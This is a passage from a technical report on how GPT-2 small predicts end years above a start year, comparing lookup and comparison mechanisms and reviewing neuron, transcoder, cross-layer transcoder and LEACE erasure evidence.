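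| Neurons | Squared total captured, best possible | Range rules | Per-year lookup | Average jump at the cutoff, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 51% | 2% | 1% |
| 3 | 93% | 76% | 6% | 3% |
| 7 | 97% | 88% | 14% | 7% |
| 15 | 99% | 95% | 28% | 15% |
| 99 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Range rules approach the full triangle much faster than a per-year lookup does, because each rule applies to many start years. The average jump is the same in all three columns, but the optimal terms give most start years a small step, while each range rule or per-year neuron gives one start year a complete step and adds nothing at the other cutoffs. The rough greater-than pattern in the sum of MLP 10's top ten neurons is consistent with this, since ten products are enough to produce a recognisable triangle but not a clean edge.

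Real neurons need not follow the optimal directions. Most of the optimal profiles require strongly negative activations, which GELU prevents. GPT-2 was also trained to predict ordinary text, in which some years are more common than others and events have typical lengths, rather than to reproduce a triangle of ones. Several neurons may also have nearly the same effect. The calculation gives the lowest squared error that K neurons could achieve, and GPT-2 may need many more than K to match it.

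The triangle is also stricter than the task requires, because only differences within a row matter. A single neuron that always favours later years ranks every valid year above every invalid one, but it would predict 99 for every start year.

With two neurons, the prediction can follow the start year. Suppose the logit of end year y is

−(y − x − 10)²/98 = −y²/98 + (x + 10)·y/49 − (x + 10)²/98

The last term is the same for every end year, so softmax removes it. The first term needs a neuron with a constant activation, and the second needs one whose activation is x + 10. Together they produce a bell curve of probabilities centred ten years after the start year. If softmax covers only two-digit years and the start year isn't near either end of the range, the probability difference is about 83%, close to GPT-2's 81.7%. The probabilities stay above half their peak for about 17 years, similar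 to the 15 to 20 years in GPT-2's output. But the cutoff sharpness is only 0.8%, compared with GPT-2's 6.0% (own calculation).

This two-neuron example is a very simple comparison mechanism, because one quantity that grows with the start year sets the position of the whole curve. A narrower curve would have a sharper cutoff but would lose the long stretch of likely years. A curve with both that stretch and an abrupt lower edge takes many more products, whether the neurons use the start year's size or store separate answers, so the large number of neurons involved in GPT-2 is not evidence for a lookup.

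### Two meanings of "lookup"

Researchers use "lookup" for two claims about MLPs, and only the stronger one conflicts with a comparison mechanism. The weaker claim follows from the formula for an MLP layer. It treats a neuron's input weights as a key and its output vector as a value. How well the incoming vector matches the key determines how much of the value the layer adds.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that this calculation is almost the same as that of a neural memory, an earlier kind of network component that retrieves stored vectors. The only difference is that a neural memory applies softmax to the matches, which makes the weights sum to 1, while an MLP does not.

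Geva and colleagues sampled 160 such keys from a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia articles to find out what the keys match. Graduate students looked for patterns in the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly, and found at least one pattern for every key. One key in layer 13 was most active on text that ended within a time range, such as "between 3 pm and 7". This pattern resembles the year-span prompt, but it covers a whole class of texts rather than a single number.

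The layers in that model also did not retrieve one entry at a time. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons. In at least about 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every one of its values. Unlike an ordinary table, which returns only the answers entered in it, a layer can sum many values to produce an answer that no single neuron stores.

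Chen and colleagues extend the key-value description to attention heads. In a head, the keys and values come from earlier positions in the text, while an MLP's values are fixed weights. By this description, the heads that copy the start year to the last position also perform a lookup, and so does the two-neuron bell curve. Their paper's title, *Every Component Is a Lookup*, is therefore compatible with any of the designs in the five-year example. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also writes the layer as a sum over neurons and describes knowledge retrieval as one interpretation of it.

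The strong claim is that GPT-2 looks up a separate answer for each start year. Hanna and colleagues raised a version of this, in which the attention heads might pass on the start year and the MLPs might then raise the probability of the end years they have memorised as greater. This conflicts with a comparison mechanism, because the size of the start year would play no part in finding the answer.

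Range rules fall between a comparison and a lookup because they store fixed responses but group start years by their order. The difference is partly one of degree. A range rule that covers a single start year is the same as one entry in a per-year lookup. At the other extreme, one rule could be active for all start years up to 32 and raise only 33, the next could be active up to 33 and raise only 34, and so on. That set of rules mirrors the threshold design and produces the same table. The number of neighbouring start years that activate a unit is therefore informative, but it does not reveal whether the unit detects their size or their individual tokens.

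### A test set with no unseen start years

New inputs can usually distinguish memorised answers from a general rule. Someone who has only memorised the multiplication table up to 12 × 12 will fail at 13 × 14. The year-span task offers no such inputs, because the standard evaluation already covers all 97 start years, which are all common two-digit tokens. Combining the 120 nouns with the 768 years in the pool for the baseline measurement gives 92,160 prompts (own calculation), but they contain the same 97 start-year tokens. New nouns and centuries can show whether the mechanism depends on a particular context, but not how it gets from 32 to the years above 32.

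Better metrics cannot distinguish these designs either, because two designs that produce the same table M give the same probabilities, and so the same score on any metric calculated from those probabilities. GPT-2's high probability difference and positive cutoff sharpness are compatible with a per-year lookup, a comparison mechanism or a set of range rules.

Storage limits do not rule out a lookup. A complete table of 97 start years and 100 end years has 9,700 entries, while MLP 10 alone has about 4.7 million weights (own calculation). Arithmetic is harder to memorise. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied problems such as "226 − 68 =" in larger models, including Llama3-8B, with numbers up to 1,000. For addition, 501,501 ordered pairs of whole numbers have a sum within that limit (own calculation), so a model's training data is unlikely to include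 them all, and researchers can test the model on rare ones.

Testing a model on unseen start years would require training a new one on text without, for example, any year spans starting in 57. The text would still need the token 57 in prices, ages and page numbers so that the model could learn how large it is. A per-year lookup would then have no entry for 57, but a comparison mechanism could still place the cutoff correctly. To test the existing GPT-2, researchers have to intervene on its computation or change the form of the number.

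### Three tests that could separate the designs

The rows, columns and blocks of errors in the five-year example are also predictions for what happens when neurons are deleted from real networks, though the patterns will be less clean. If several neurons do the same job, deleting one may change almost nothing, so an experimenter has to delete whole groups. The choice of group matters because neurons chosen for their average importance may belong to many different rules, and the errors from deleting them would overlap.

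Nikankin and colleagues grouped neurons by what activates them. They plotted each important neuron's activation for all pairs of input numbers, combined the plot with the neuron's output pattern, and checked whether the result matched one of several simple types. One neuron, for instance, was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made the model more likely to output those results. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type. They then removed all the neurons of one type and compared the model's accuracy on 100 prompts that fitted the type with its accuracy on 100 that did not.

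The second set of prompts makes this test useful, because equal damage to both sets would mean that the neurons support arithmetic in general, while damage only to the matching prompts would point to a specific rule. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a combination of many simple heuristics rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation. Their range neurons resemble range rules, which makes it plausible that language models learn such units. This finding is not direct evidence about GPT-2 small, because the models they studied are much larger and most of the tasks require one exact answer that depends on two given numbers.

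Suppose an experimenter finds a direction in the residual stream along which the vectors for start years are ordered by size. The experimenter runs a prompt with the start year 32 and moves its vector along this direction by the distance between 32 and 37, leaving everything else unchanged. If a comparison mechanism uses this direction, the cutoff should move to about 37. In the bell-curve example, adding 5 to the second neuron's activation moves the whole curve by exactly five years.

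In a per-year lookup, the altered vector matches the key for 32 less well, but it need not match the key for 37, because the other features that identify 37 are missing. The prediction should become weaker or more mixed, but the cutoff should not move in an orderly way. With range rules, the cutoff should move in steps as the vector leaves one run of years and enters another, though the steps could be too small to notice if many runs overlap.

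The shift must change only the size, because replacing the entire vector with the one from a prompt with 37 would supply a different start year and move the cutoff in every design. A negative result would not rule out a comparison, since the experimenter may have chosen a direction that the MLPs do not use, or the model may represent size in several places at once.

A comparison mechanism could work on any number whose size reaches it, but a lookup could also work on prices or lists. A price written as 1732 still contains the token "32". If the attention heads deliver that token to the same MLPs, a per-year lookup will give the same answers as before. Success in a new context therefore shows that the context can activate the circuit, but not whether the circuit compares numbers or looks up answers.

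Formats that use other tokens for the same number are more informative, because a table keyed to two-digit tokens has no entry for "thirty-two". But the early layers might convert the words into nearly the same vector as "32" before the late MLPs receive it, so the test works best together with measurements of those vectors. Failure can also be ambiguous, because a model that represents size correctly may still be unable to predict smaller numbers if it never learned to connect the start year to the necessary output patterns.

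## Do learned features of the same layers respond to single years or to ranges?

The neuron heatmaps don't show how many start years a typical unit in the late MLPs covers. Two later studies investigated this using features, the units of a second network that researchers train to imitate GPT-2's MLP layers. A 2024 study of MLP 10 suggests that the layer contains rules that apply to ranges of years. A later study by Goodfire, an interpretability research company, found some features that are active for a run of start years, one that is active only for start year 11, and others that depend on a year's last digit.

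### Why researchers train a substitute for an MLP

A language model probably represents many more concepts than it has neurons. *Circuit Tracing* (2025), a methods paper in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, describes the usual explanation, superposition, in which the model spreads each concept over many neurons, so a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. A list of important neurons can therefore be long and hard to interpret even if they implement a simple rule.

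*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, reports that in Pythia-70M, a small language model, circuits of about 100 learned features explain most of the model's subject-verb agreement behaviour, while it takes about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. GPT-2's year-span task may be similar, since Haider and colleagues' pruned model still contained 619 neurons in MLP 10.

Sparse autoencoders, the older kind of feature-learning network, reconstruct a vector that the model has already computed. They help to show what an MLP's output contains, but not how the layer produced it. A transcoder imitates the whole calculation instead. It takes the MLP's input x and predicts the MLP's output. Apart from a constant, the prediction is

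T(x) = z₁(x)·d₁ + z₂(x)·d₂ + …, where zᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ determine when feature i is active, and dᵢ is the feature's fixed output vector. Training reduces the squared difference between T(x) and the MLP's output and penalises large activations. This penalty makes most features exactly zero on any given input. Transcoders usually have many more features than the MLP has neurons, so each feature can be more specialised.

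The formula has the same form as an MLP's, so each feature has an activation profile and an output pattern, and like a neuron it cannot set every cutoff on its own. Features are more practical to work with because only a few are active at once. They also make the circuit easier to trace backwards because, as long as a later feature stays active, an earlier feature's influence on it is the earlier feature's activation times a number that depends only on the weights.

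### The leading features of MLP 10

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (June 2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda applied a transcoder to MLP 10. They ran 100 year-span prompts and selected the 100 transcoder features whose activations varied most across them, along with the 100 most variable MLP 10 neurons for comparison. They then kept only the top k features or neurons, set the rest to zero, and measured how well GPT-2 still performed the task.

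With fewer than 24 units, features did better than the same number of neurons. Adding the 24th feature, number 5315, caused a sharp drop in performance, and Dunefsky and colleagues removed it after seeing the result. One feature can do this much damage because nearly all the others are set to zero, so nothing offsets its errors (own inference). Any advantage in larger sets depends on removing that feature after the fact, so the result for small sets is more reliable.

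Even for small sets, the comparison is somewhat biased towards features, because a wide transcoder offers more candidates. Ranking by variance may also have picked poor neurons, because a neuron can vary a lot with the start year without affecting the end years much. Hanna and colleagues' ranking by patching might have produced a stronger set of the same size. The result shows that features can describe MLP 10's contribution more compactly, but not that GPT-2 computes with them.

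Dunefsky and colleagues plotted how active the three highest-variance features were for each start year and which end years they raised or lowered. They suggest that MLP 10 has features that fire on ranges of years and raise the years that follow, which would make them range rules.

However, ranking features by variance makes the top three likely to respond to ranges. If a feature has an activation of 1 for a share s of the start years and 0 for the rest, its variance is s(1 − s), which is largest when s is one half. If the prompts cover 100 start years evenly, the variance is 0.25 for a feature active for 50 years, 0.09 for 10 years, and about 0.01 for a single year. A single-year feature would need to be about five times as strongly active as the 50-year feature to get the same rank (own calculation). The top three would therefore probably be broad even if most lower-ranked features responded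 to one year each. Their plots are good evidence that broad features exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

### One transcoder for all twelve layers

A transcoder for MLP 10 leaves out MLPs 8, 9 and 11, which also contribute to the cutoff. Each layer could have its own transcoder, but *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that if a feature's effect persists across several layers, each layer's transcoder tends to learn its own copy. One computation then appears as several disconnected units.

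A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) avoids this by giving each feature several output vectors. The feature reads the input of one MLP and contributes to the predicted output of that MLP and of every later one. The predicted output of MLP m is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to m:

Tₘ = Σ zᵢ·dᵢ,ₘ

where dᵢ,ₘ is the output vector of feature i for MLP m. A feature in layer 8, for instance, can contribute directly to the predicted outputs of MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11.

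Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested whether a CLT would recover the greater-than circuit. The undated study follows the method of *Circuit Tracing*, so it is from 2025 or later. Goodfire trained the CLT on 100 million tokens of web text from FineWeb. The CLT has 49,152 features per layer and 589,824 in total, or 16 per MLP neuron in GPT-2 (own calculation). On average, 79 features were active. Goodfire reports a token accuracy of 59%, which appears to measure how often GPT-2 makes the same top prediction when the CLT replaces all of its MLPs.

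Goodfire then built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, and its edges estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the logits. Extra nodes represent the part of the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reproduce. Goodfire took the ten end tokens with the highest logits and listed the 16 features with the largest attributions to each. This gave 160 features before duplicates were removed.

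To see what these features do for other start years, Goodfire ran about 100 prompts that differed only in the start year. For each feature, it summed the output vectors for all layers and applied the logit lens to the sum, which gives a heatmap like those for neurons. Goodfire also collected the passages of ordinary text that activated each feature most.

They chose nine features to describe in detail because these were particularly clear or interesting. The layers in the table below are inferred by assuming that Goodfire numbered the features consecutively from layer 0. This puts feature 425104 in layer 8, which matches the one layer Goodfire states (own calculation).

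| Feature | Layer | Active for start years | Effect on end years | Most active in ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | nearly all, to a similar degree | raises those above 12, especially above 60 | on later dates in passages full of dates |
| 407684 | 8 | nearly all, to a similar degree | raises those above about 15, strongly lowers those below | before the largest number in a sequence, including prices and percentages |
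| 451291 | 9 | many, with gaps | mostly raises those above 39, with exceptions | before larger numbers in a sequence |
| 461858 | 9 | 06 to 14 | raises those from 11 to about 30, lowers later ones | before larger numbers between 10 and 30 |
| 349410 | 7 | 11 only | raises those around 11 | before numbers under 30 |
| 402486 | 8 | below 27 | raises those in the same low range, lowers later ones | before numbers under 31 |
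| 399423 | 8 | odd years | raises even years, lowers odd ones | before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons" |
| 456115 | 9 | not reported | raises multiples of 5, lowers years ending in 1, 4, 6 or 9 | on punctuation near the token 5 |
| 475549 | 9 | mainly those ending in 1 | raises years ending in 2 | before the number 2 |

### Features that ignore the start year

Feature 425104 has the largest attribution to end year 18 on the 1711 prompt, but its heatmap hardly changes from row to row. For start year 90, it still raises end year 62, which is invalid because it comes before 90. Like MLP 10's fourth-ranked neuron, the feature makes late years more likely on almost every prompt.

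Goodfire found this puzzling, because in ordinary text the same feature is most active on the later dates in a passage, including one in Roman numerals. The researchers speculate that the heatmap misses interactions between features because it shows each one in isolation. A simpler explanation is that the feature may signal "a later date comes next" (own inference). Every prompt in the year-span task ends where a later date should follow, whatever the start year, so such a feature would have a nearly constant activation profile. It could help GPT-2 recognise that the sentence calls for a later year, while other units determine how late it has to be.

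The heatmap also shows a change from lowering to raising at about end year 12. Goodfire calls this expected, since the prompt's start year was 11. But a feature's output pattern is fixed, so the change stays at 12 even when the start year is 80. The prompt determined which features the researchers found, because they looked for large effects on the end years that GPT-2 favours after 1711. A prompt from 1760 would probably have led them to features with a change near 60 (own inference).

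### Features for a range

Feature 461858 is the clearest range rule in the set. It is active for the nine start years from 06 to 14 and promotes end years from 11 to about 30. The lower end of that range is exactly right for start year 10. For start year 14, the feature also promotes 11, 12, 13 and 14, which are invalid, so other units have to offset this (own inference). Goodfire suggests that other prompts would activate many similar features, each covering its own narrow range.

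Feature 402486 seems to work against the task. It is active only for start years below 27, and it promotes years in that same range and suppresses later ones. Goodfire describes this as an inverse greater-than mechanism. The feature ranked 14th of 137 by estimated influence.

But GPT-2's output also has a rough upper limit, so after 1711 the model should assign 20 a higher probability than 80. A feature that lowers late years after an early start year contributes to that limit (own inference). Feature 407684 lowers the years below about 15 and raises the rest. When both features are active, only the years between about 15 and 27 are raised by both. The sum of these two crude features thus begins to resemble the band of likely years that GPT-2 predicts, though neither follows the start year closely.

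### Features for last digits

Three of Goodfire's features group years by their last digit. Their start or end years are spread from 00 to 99, so they are neither range rules nor entries for single years.

The parity feature, 399423, is active for odd start years and raises even end years. It ranked 6th of 146 features by its effect on end year 20. Goodfire interprets it as an abstract feature for opposites, since it is also active before "cons" in "pros and cons". In the year-span task, it has the useful side effect of discouraging the model from repeating the start year. For example, it raises 12 relative to 11 when the start year is 11. But it raises 10 just as much as 12, so it does little to sharpen the cutoff (own inference).

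Feature 475549 raises years ending in 2 when the start year ends in 1. For start year 11, it raises the next year, 12, but also 02, 22, 32 and so on. Feature 461858 adds the approximate size, because it raises only the years from 11 to about 30. Both features raise 12 and 22 (own inference). Goodfire notes that the features resemble those Anthropic's researchers found in a model's circuit for adding two-digit numbers. If GPT-2 combines last digits with approximate sizes, it could place a precise cutoff without a separate unit for every start year, but Goodfire did not test this combination.

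The multiples-of-five feature, 456115, fits the cutoff less well. It would help for start year 14, since it lowers 14 and raises 15, but hurt for start year 15, since it raises 15 and lowers the valid year 16. It may simply reflect that writers mention round numbers more often (own inference).

### Is feature 349410 an entry in a lookup?

Feature 349410 is the best candidate for a per-year lookup. Its heatmap is zero for every start year except 11, and Goodfire writes that features with such narrow ranges look "more like special-case lookups" than the neurons in the 2023 study. But there are several reasons to doubt that it stores the answer for start year 11.

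Feature 349410 raises values around 11, whereas a lookup entry for 11 should raise 12 and the following years and leave 11 and earlier years low. The feature's output resembles the copy of the start year that the attention heads deliver to the last position, and also the diagonal in MLP 8's output (own inference). The feature may therefore pass the start year to later layers, rather than the list of years after it. Its position supports this reading. If the numbering is consecutive, the feature belongs to layer 7, before any of the four MLPs that produce the cutoff, and only four of the seven heads that attend to the start year have added their output by then.

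Using a single prompt also meant that any narrow feature found would respond to start year 11. A feature active only for start year 57 is zero on the 1711 prompt and cannot appear in its graph. The selection therefore could not reveal whether start year 57 has its own feature. A per-year lookup needs such a feature for most or all start years.

Finding even one single-year feature on one prompt might mean that there are dozens on others (own inference), because broad features are much more likely to turn up on any one prompt. If each start year had its own graph, a feature active for nine start years would appear in nine of the 97 graphs, while a feature active for one would appear in only one. But 11 is a poor example to generalise from. Numbers up to 12 occur as months and hours, and those up to 31 as days, so a model has many uses for features about small numbers that it would not have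 for 57 or 83. The limit of 31 in the ordinary-text examples for feature 402486 fits this explanation well.

Ordinary text provides further evidence against a strict lookup, because feature 349410 is active there before many different numbers under 30, in timestamps, dates, forum posts and technical specifications, often without an 11 nearby. Goodfire has no settled explanation for the mismatch. It suggests that the heatmap leaves out interactions between features. That may explain unexpected effects on the end years, but it cannot easily explain why the feature is active for some inputs and not others, because the researchers measured the activations with GPT-2's original MLP outputs restored, so each feature received the same input as in the intact model (own inference). More probably, the feature is active when a small number is likely to come next, and in this one sentence only the start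 year 11 makes that likely enough to activate it.

A sparse network can also make a response look narrower than it is. Suppose a direction in GPT-2's residual stream responds most to 11, somewhat less to 10 and 12, and weakly to 08 and 14. Training the sparse network penalises weak activations, and its ReLU sets everything below a threshold to zero. The learned feature could then be active only for 11, even though the direction also responds to neighbouring years.

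Goodfire suggests choosing features by their combined scores over many prompts, which might remove distracting ones. This would make lookups harder to detect, because averaging makes single-year features look unimportant, as it does with single-year neurons. It would be better to select features separately for each of the 97 start years, then count how many start years activate each one (own suggestion).

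### Does the substitute divide the work as GPT-2 does?

All of these observations concern features of transcoders, which are trained to reproduce an MLP's output but may do so by a different mechanism. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting, where many different algorithms produce the same sorted list.

CLTs also only partly reproduce the outputs they are trained to match. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a software library for training CLTs, reports that its CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explained about 70% to 80% of the variance in those outputs. Fine details such as the step from YY to YY + 1 could lie partly in the unexplained 20% to 30%.

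CLTs have another weakness that can make it harder to tell a comparison from a lookup. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) trained them on a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit was known. The CLTs could replace a computation of several successive steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same results. GPT-2's late MLPs build on one another's results, but a CLT feature in layer 7 or 8 can write directly to the outputs of all of them, so a gradual computation could appear as a direct association between a start year and its end years. If the numbering assumption holds, none of Goodfire's nine features is in layer 10 or 11, where GPT-2 itself does much of the computation. This is consistent with this concern, although the researchers chose the nine by hand and the full graph contains many features in the later layers.

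Another way to assess a feature is to check whether it matches one of the model's own neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, did this for 13 transcoders of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if its input and output vectors both point in nearly the same directions as those of a single neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for about half or more of all feature activations. When they retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point, most of the features that reappeared were neuron features.

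Neuron features also had most of the effect in arithmetic. Earlier research had traced addition in Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found features matching these neurons in three transcoders. Removing the features' contributions reduced the model's accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and no other features had strong effects on addition.

None of the 13 transcoders was for GPT-2, and all worked on single layers, but the results still suggest what to expect of a feature like 349410. Transcoder features were active only about a third as often as the neurons they matched, which supports the idea that sparse training narrows a response. In another test, with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Transcoders therefore readily form features for one specific combination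 of words even where no single neuron does, and Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such features.

They also examined two CLTs and found that the more a feature relied on its output vectors for later layers, the less it resembled any neuron, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. They interpret this as preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections do not match the original model's computation. Goodfire did not compare its features' vectors with those of GPT-2's neurons, or report whether a second training run would produce an 11-only feature again. Either check would show whether feature 349410 reflects a part of GPT-2 or just one way of dividing up its computation.

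The units that Yan and colleagues derived from GPT-2's output weights avoid part of this problem because they don't require training a separate network. The two layer 10 units that were most active on years, both labelled "numeric/year", ranked 32nd and 85th overall for the greater-than task. None of the three leading units in layer 6 or layer 8 received that label. The years quoted for the first layer 10 unit all have endings in the upper half of the range, which would fit a unit that responds to a range of late start years. But those years come from passages about the naming of lobsters, and zoologists count species names only from 1758 onwards, so the passages contained few 18th-century years with lower endings. The unit could equally respond to every year. Plotting its activation for each start year on the year-span prompts would distinguish the two possibilities.

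## Does the computation use the size of the number?

Researchers cannot tell from an activation profile whether a unit responds to a number's size or to individual tokens, so they have to examine the MLPs' inputs and test the effect of changing them. Hanna and colleagues found that the inputs to GPT-2's late MLPs represent the start years in numerical order, but they could not show that this order matters much for the output. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues, 2026) showed that number size controls the answer in a larger model, though for a different kind of comparison.

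### Ordered start years in GPT-2

Hanna and colleagues used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. They ran 97 prompts, one for each start year, and plotted the vectors from the last position along the first two of these directions. The inputs to MLP 8 lie along a curve in order of start year, and the inputs to the later MLPs look similar. The output of a7.h10, one of the heads that deliver the start year, is also ordered this way, but the output of a7.h8, a head outside the circuit, is not.

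A curve of this kind could produce the profile of MLP 10's third-ranked neuron, which is inactive for start years from about 10 to 50. In a two-dimensional plot, a neuron is active on one side of a straight line. If the curve bends in only one direction, the line crosses it at most twice, so the neuron is active either for a run of neighbouring start years or for all the years outside such a run (own inference).

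GPT-2's token embeddings already have this order, so the heads do not create it. The exception is 02 to 09, which form a separate cluster, perhaps because numbers with a leading zero occur mostly in dates and clock times (own inference). The heads only have to merge this cluster with the other numbers and carry the result to the last position.

Earlier work on a small network trained on modular addition led Hanna and colleagues to suspect that the order was relevant. That network's number representations became structured only when it stopped overfitting and began to generalise. But order can also arise when a model does not use it to compare numbers. The tokens 57 and 58 appear in similar texts, so training would probably give them similar embeddings even in a model that looked up a separate answer for each (own inference). *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean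 Challenge* (2026) reports a related result in Llama-3.2-1B, where improving the model's internal representation of last digits did not let it add longer numbers than those it had trained on.

### Erasing the start year with LEACE

In their first causal test, Hanna and colleagues removed the dimensions that PCA had found, and GPT-2's performance changed little. But PCA ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, and the MLPs may rely on a direction with less variation. Hindupur and colleagues ran into this problem in their own model, where the leading principal components at the position of the first number had little effect on the answer, while another direction in the same layer controlled it.

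The second test used LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, designed it to remove everything a linear classifier could learn about a label from a set of vectors, while changing the vectors as little as possible. They proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average vector. For start years, the average vector for 32 would have to equal the averages for 33, 34 and all the others. LEACE changes each vector x to

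r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average of all the vectors. W rescales the data so that it varies equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes the correlation.

Applying LEACE to the attention heads' output lowered the probability difference by about a fifth, from 81.7% to 64.7%. Hanna and colleagues concluded that structured start-year information may not fully explain GPT-2's greater-than ability.

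How much LEACE removes depends on the labels, which the description of the experiment does not specify. If the label is the number itself, LEACE removes one direction. If each of the 97 start years is a separate class, it can remove up to 96 directions. A head in GPT-2 small writes to only 64 dimensions, so erasing all 97 classes from one head could reduce its output to a constant (own calculation).

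An example constructed for this report shows what could remain if the label is the number. Suppose each of five start years has two coordinates, one proportional to its difference from the middle year and the other proportional to the cube of that difference.

| Start year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate before LEACE | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second coordinate before LEACE | −8 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
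| First coordinate after LEACE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second coordinate after LEACE | −1.2 | 2.4 | 0 | −2.4 | 1.2 |

After the erasure, the best linear estimate of the start year is 3 for every year. But the five values are still different, so an MLP could identify each year and apply a separate answer to it. A per-year lookup would therefore still work, and a comparison mechanism that reads size from a curve could too, but a comparison mechanism that depends on the straight size direction would fail. If the erasure used five separate classes as labels instead, both coordinates would become zero for every year, and neither a lookup nor a comparison could use them.

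*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out another gap in the guarantee. Even when two groups have equal averages, a linear score can carry some information about how their members rank, and a greater-than task requires ranking.

### Why the remaining 64.7% is hard to interpret

The LEACE result could mean that GPT-2 does not use the order of the years, that it uses the order nonlinearly, or that start-year information reaches the MLPs from elsewhere. The score is also ambiguous, because favoring late years raises the probability difference. A model that ignored the start year and spread its probability evenly over 65 to 99 would score 64.9%. One that treated every start year as 50 and spread its probability over 51 to 67 would score only about 18% (own calculation). Cutoff sharpness would show whether GPT-2's cutoff still followed the start year after the erasure, but Hanna and colleagues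 report only the probability difference.

If the cutoff still followed the start year and the labels were numbers, the MLPs could have used what remained in the heads' output, such as the curve's other dimensions. If the labels were instead 97 separate classes, little information about the start year could have remained there, so it would probably have reached the MLPs by another route.

Information about the start year could plausibly reach the MLPs by other routes, since GPT-2 has 137 attention heads besides the seven in the circuit. These routes cannot be very strong, because GPT-2 scored −36.6% when the circuit received the 01-input and everything else received the true start year. But in that experiment the circuit carried a signal for the wrong year. LEACE leaves the heads' average output in place, which favours no particular start year, so a weak signal from elsewhere might have been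 enough to guide the MLPs (own inference).

Chen and colleagues found that only the embeddings and layer 0 components contributed more to MLP 8 than the circuit's heads did. The embedding at the last position represents the century token, which is the same for every start year, so despite its large contribution it carries no information about the start year. A layer 0 attention head could carry that information (own inference).

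Erasing information in only one place can also make it seem less important than it is. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from a single layer of BERT, an older language model, its predictions changed only mildly for most choices of layer. Erasing it from the input of every layer had a much larger effect on other models. In Pythia 160M, the prediction error rose from 0.90 to 2.79 bits per byte, but only to 0.99 when they erased random directions instead. Hanna and colleagues report no such random control, so some of the 17 points that GPT-2 lost may come from general damage to the model.

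The experiments provide weak evidence that GPT-2's cutoff does not depend mainly on a linear size direction in the heads' output. They provide even less evidence about curved representations of size, and they do not show that the MLPs contain a lookup.

### Models in which size does affect a comparison

El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, asked language models questions such as whether one person was born before another. The prompt names the people but not the years, so the model has to recall the years. The researchers used a regression method to find directions in Llama3-8B's internal vectors that predicted birth years, death years and latitudes. Five directions per property explained more than 80% of the variation.

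They then moved the vector for the second person or place along the first of these directions. For birth and death years, this changed the model's yes-or-no answer much more often than moving the vector in a random direction did. The gap was smaller for latitude, where the model had answered only about 56% of questions correctly before the intervention. Birth-year experiments on Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

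These results suggest that the models use the directions, but the measure counts any changed answer as an effect. It does not show whether making a birth year later changed the answer as a later year should (own inference). El-Shangiti and colleagues also did not study how the models compare the two values.

Hindupur and colleagues traced a comparison in more detail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They prompted the model for a single answer, gave the example "The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12", and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "The maximum of 61 and 35 is". They recorded the model's internal vectors for 2,000 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers (1,000 random pairs and their reversals). The two numbers always had different first digits, because Qwen reads and writes numbers one digit at a time and they scored the first digit of its answer. In a separate test, the model answered all 8,010 ordered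 pairs of different two-digit numbers correctly.

For the interventions, they ran the model on two prompts that differed in one number, such as one comparing 99 with 61 and another comparing 12 with 61. They copied part of an internal vector from the first run into the second. When this worked, the model gave 12 rather than 99 as the maximum of 12 and 61, so the copied part had changed which number the model treated as larger without changing the digits it would write.

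Some directions came from PCA and others from distributed alignment search, which trains a direction on example prompts to have the desired effect on the answer. The table shows how often the model then wrote the smaller number in full, on 400 prompts not used for training.

| Copied from the other run | First number changed | Second number changed |
|---|---|---|
| the whole layer 13 vector, at the changed number | 0.3% | 11.5% |
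| one size direction in layer 13, at the changed number | 94.0% | 78.5% |
| the two numbers' size directions together, in layer 14 | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| one answer direction after layer 15 | 100% | 65.0% |

Copying the whole vector rarely produced the smaller number in full, even though the vector contains the size direction. One reason is that the vector also carries the other number's digits. For instance, replacing the vector for 33 with the one for 70 made the model write 30. Copying only the size direction avoids this, so it is a much cleaner test than replacing the whole vector.

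The comparison takes place at the position of the second number. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size there, and the residual stream adds the two sizes along nearly perpendicular directions:

x = v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂)

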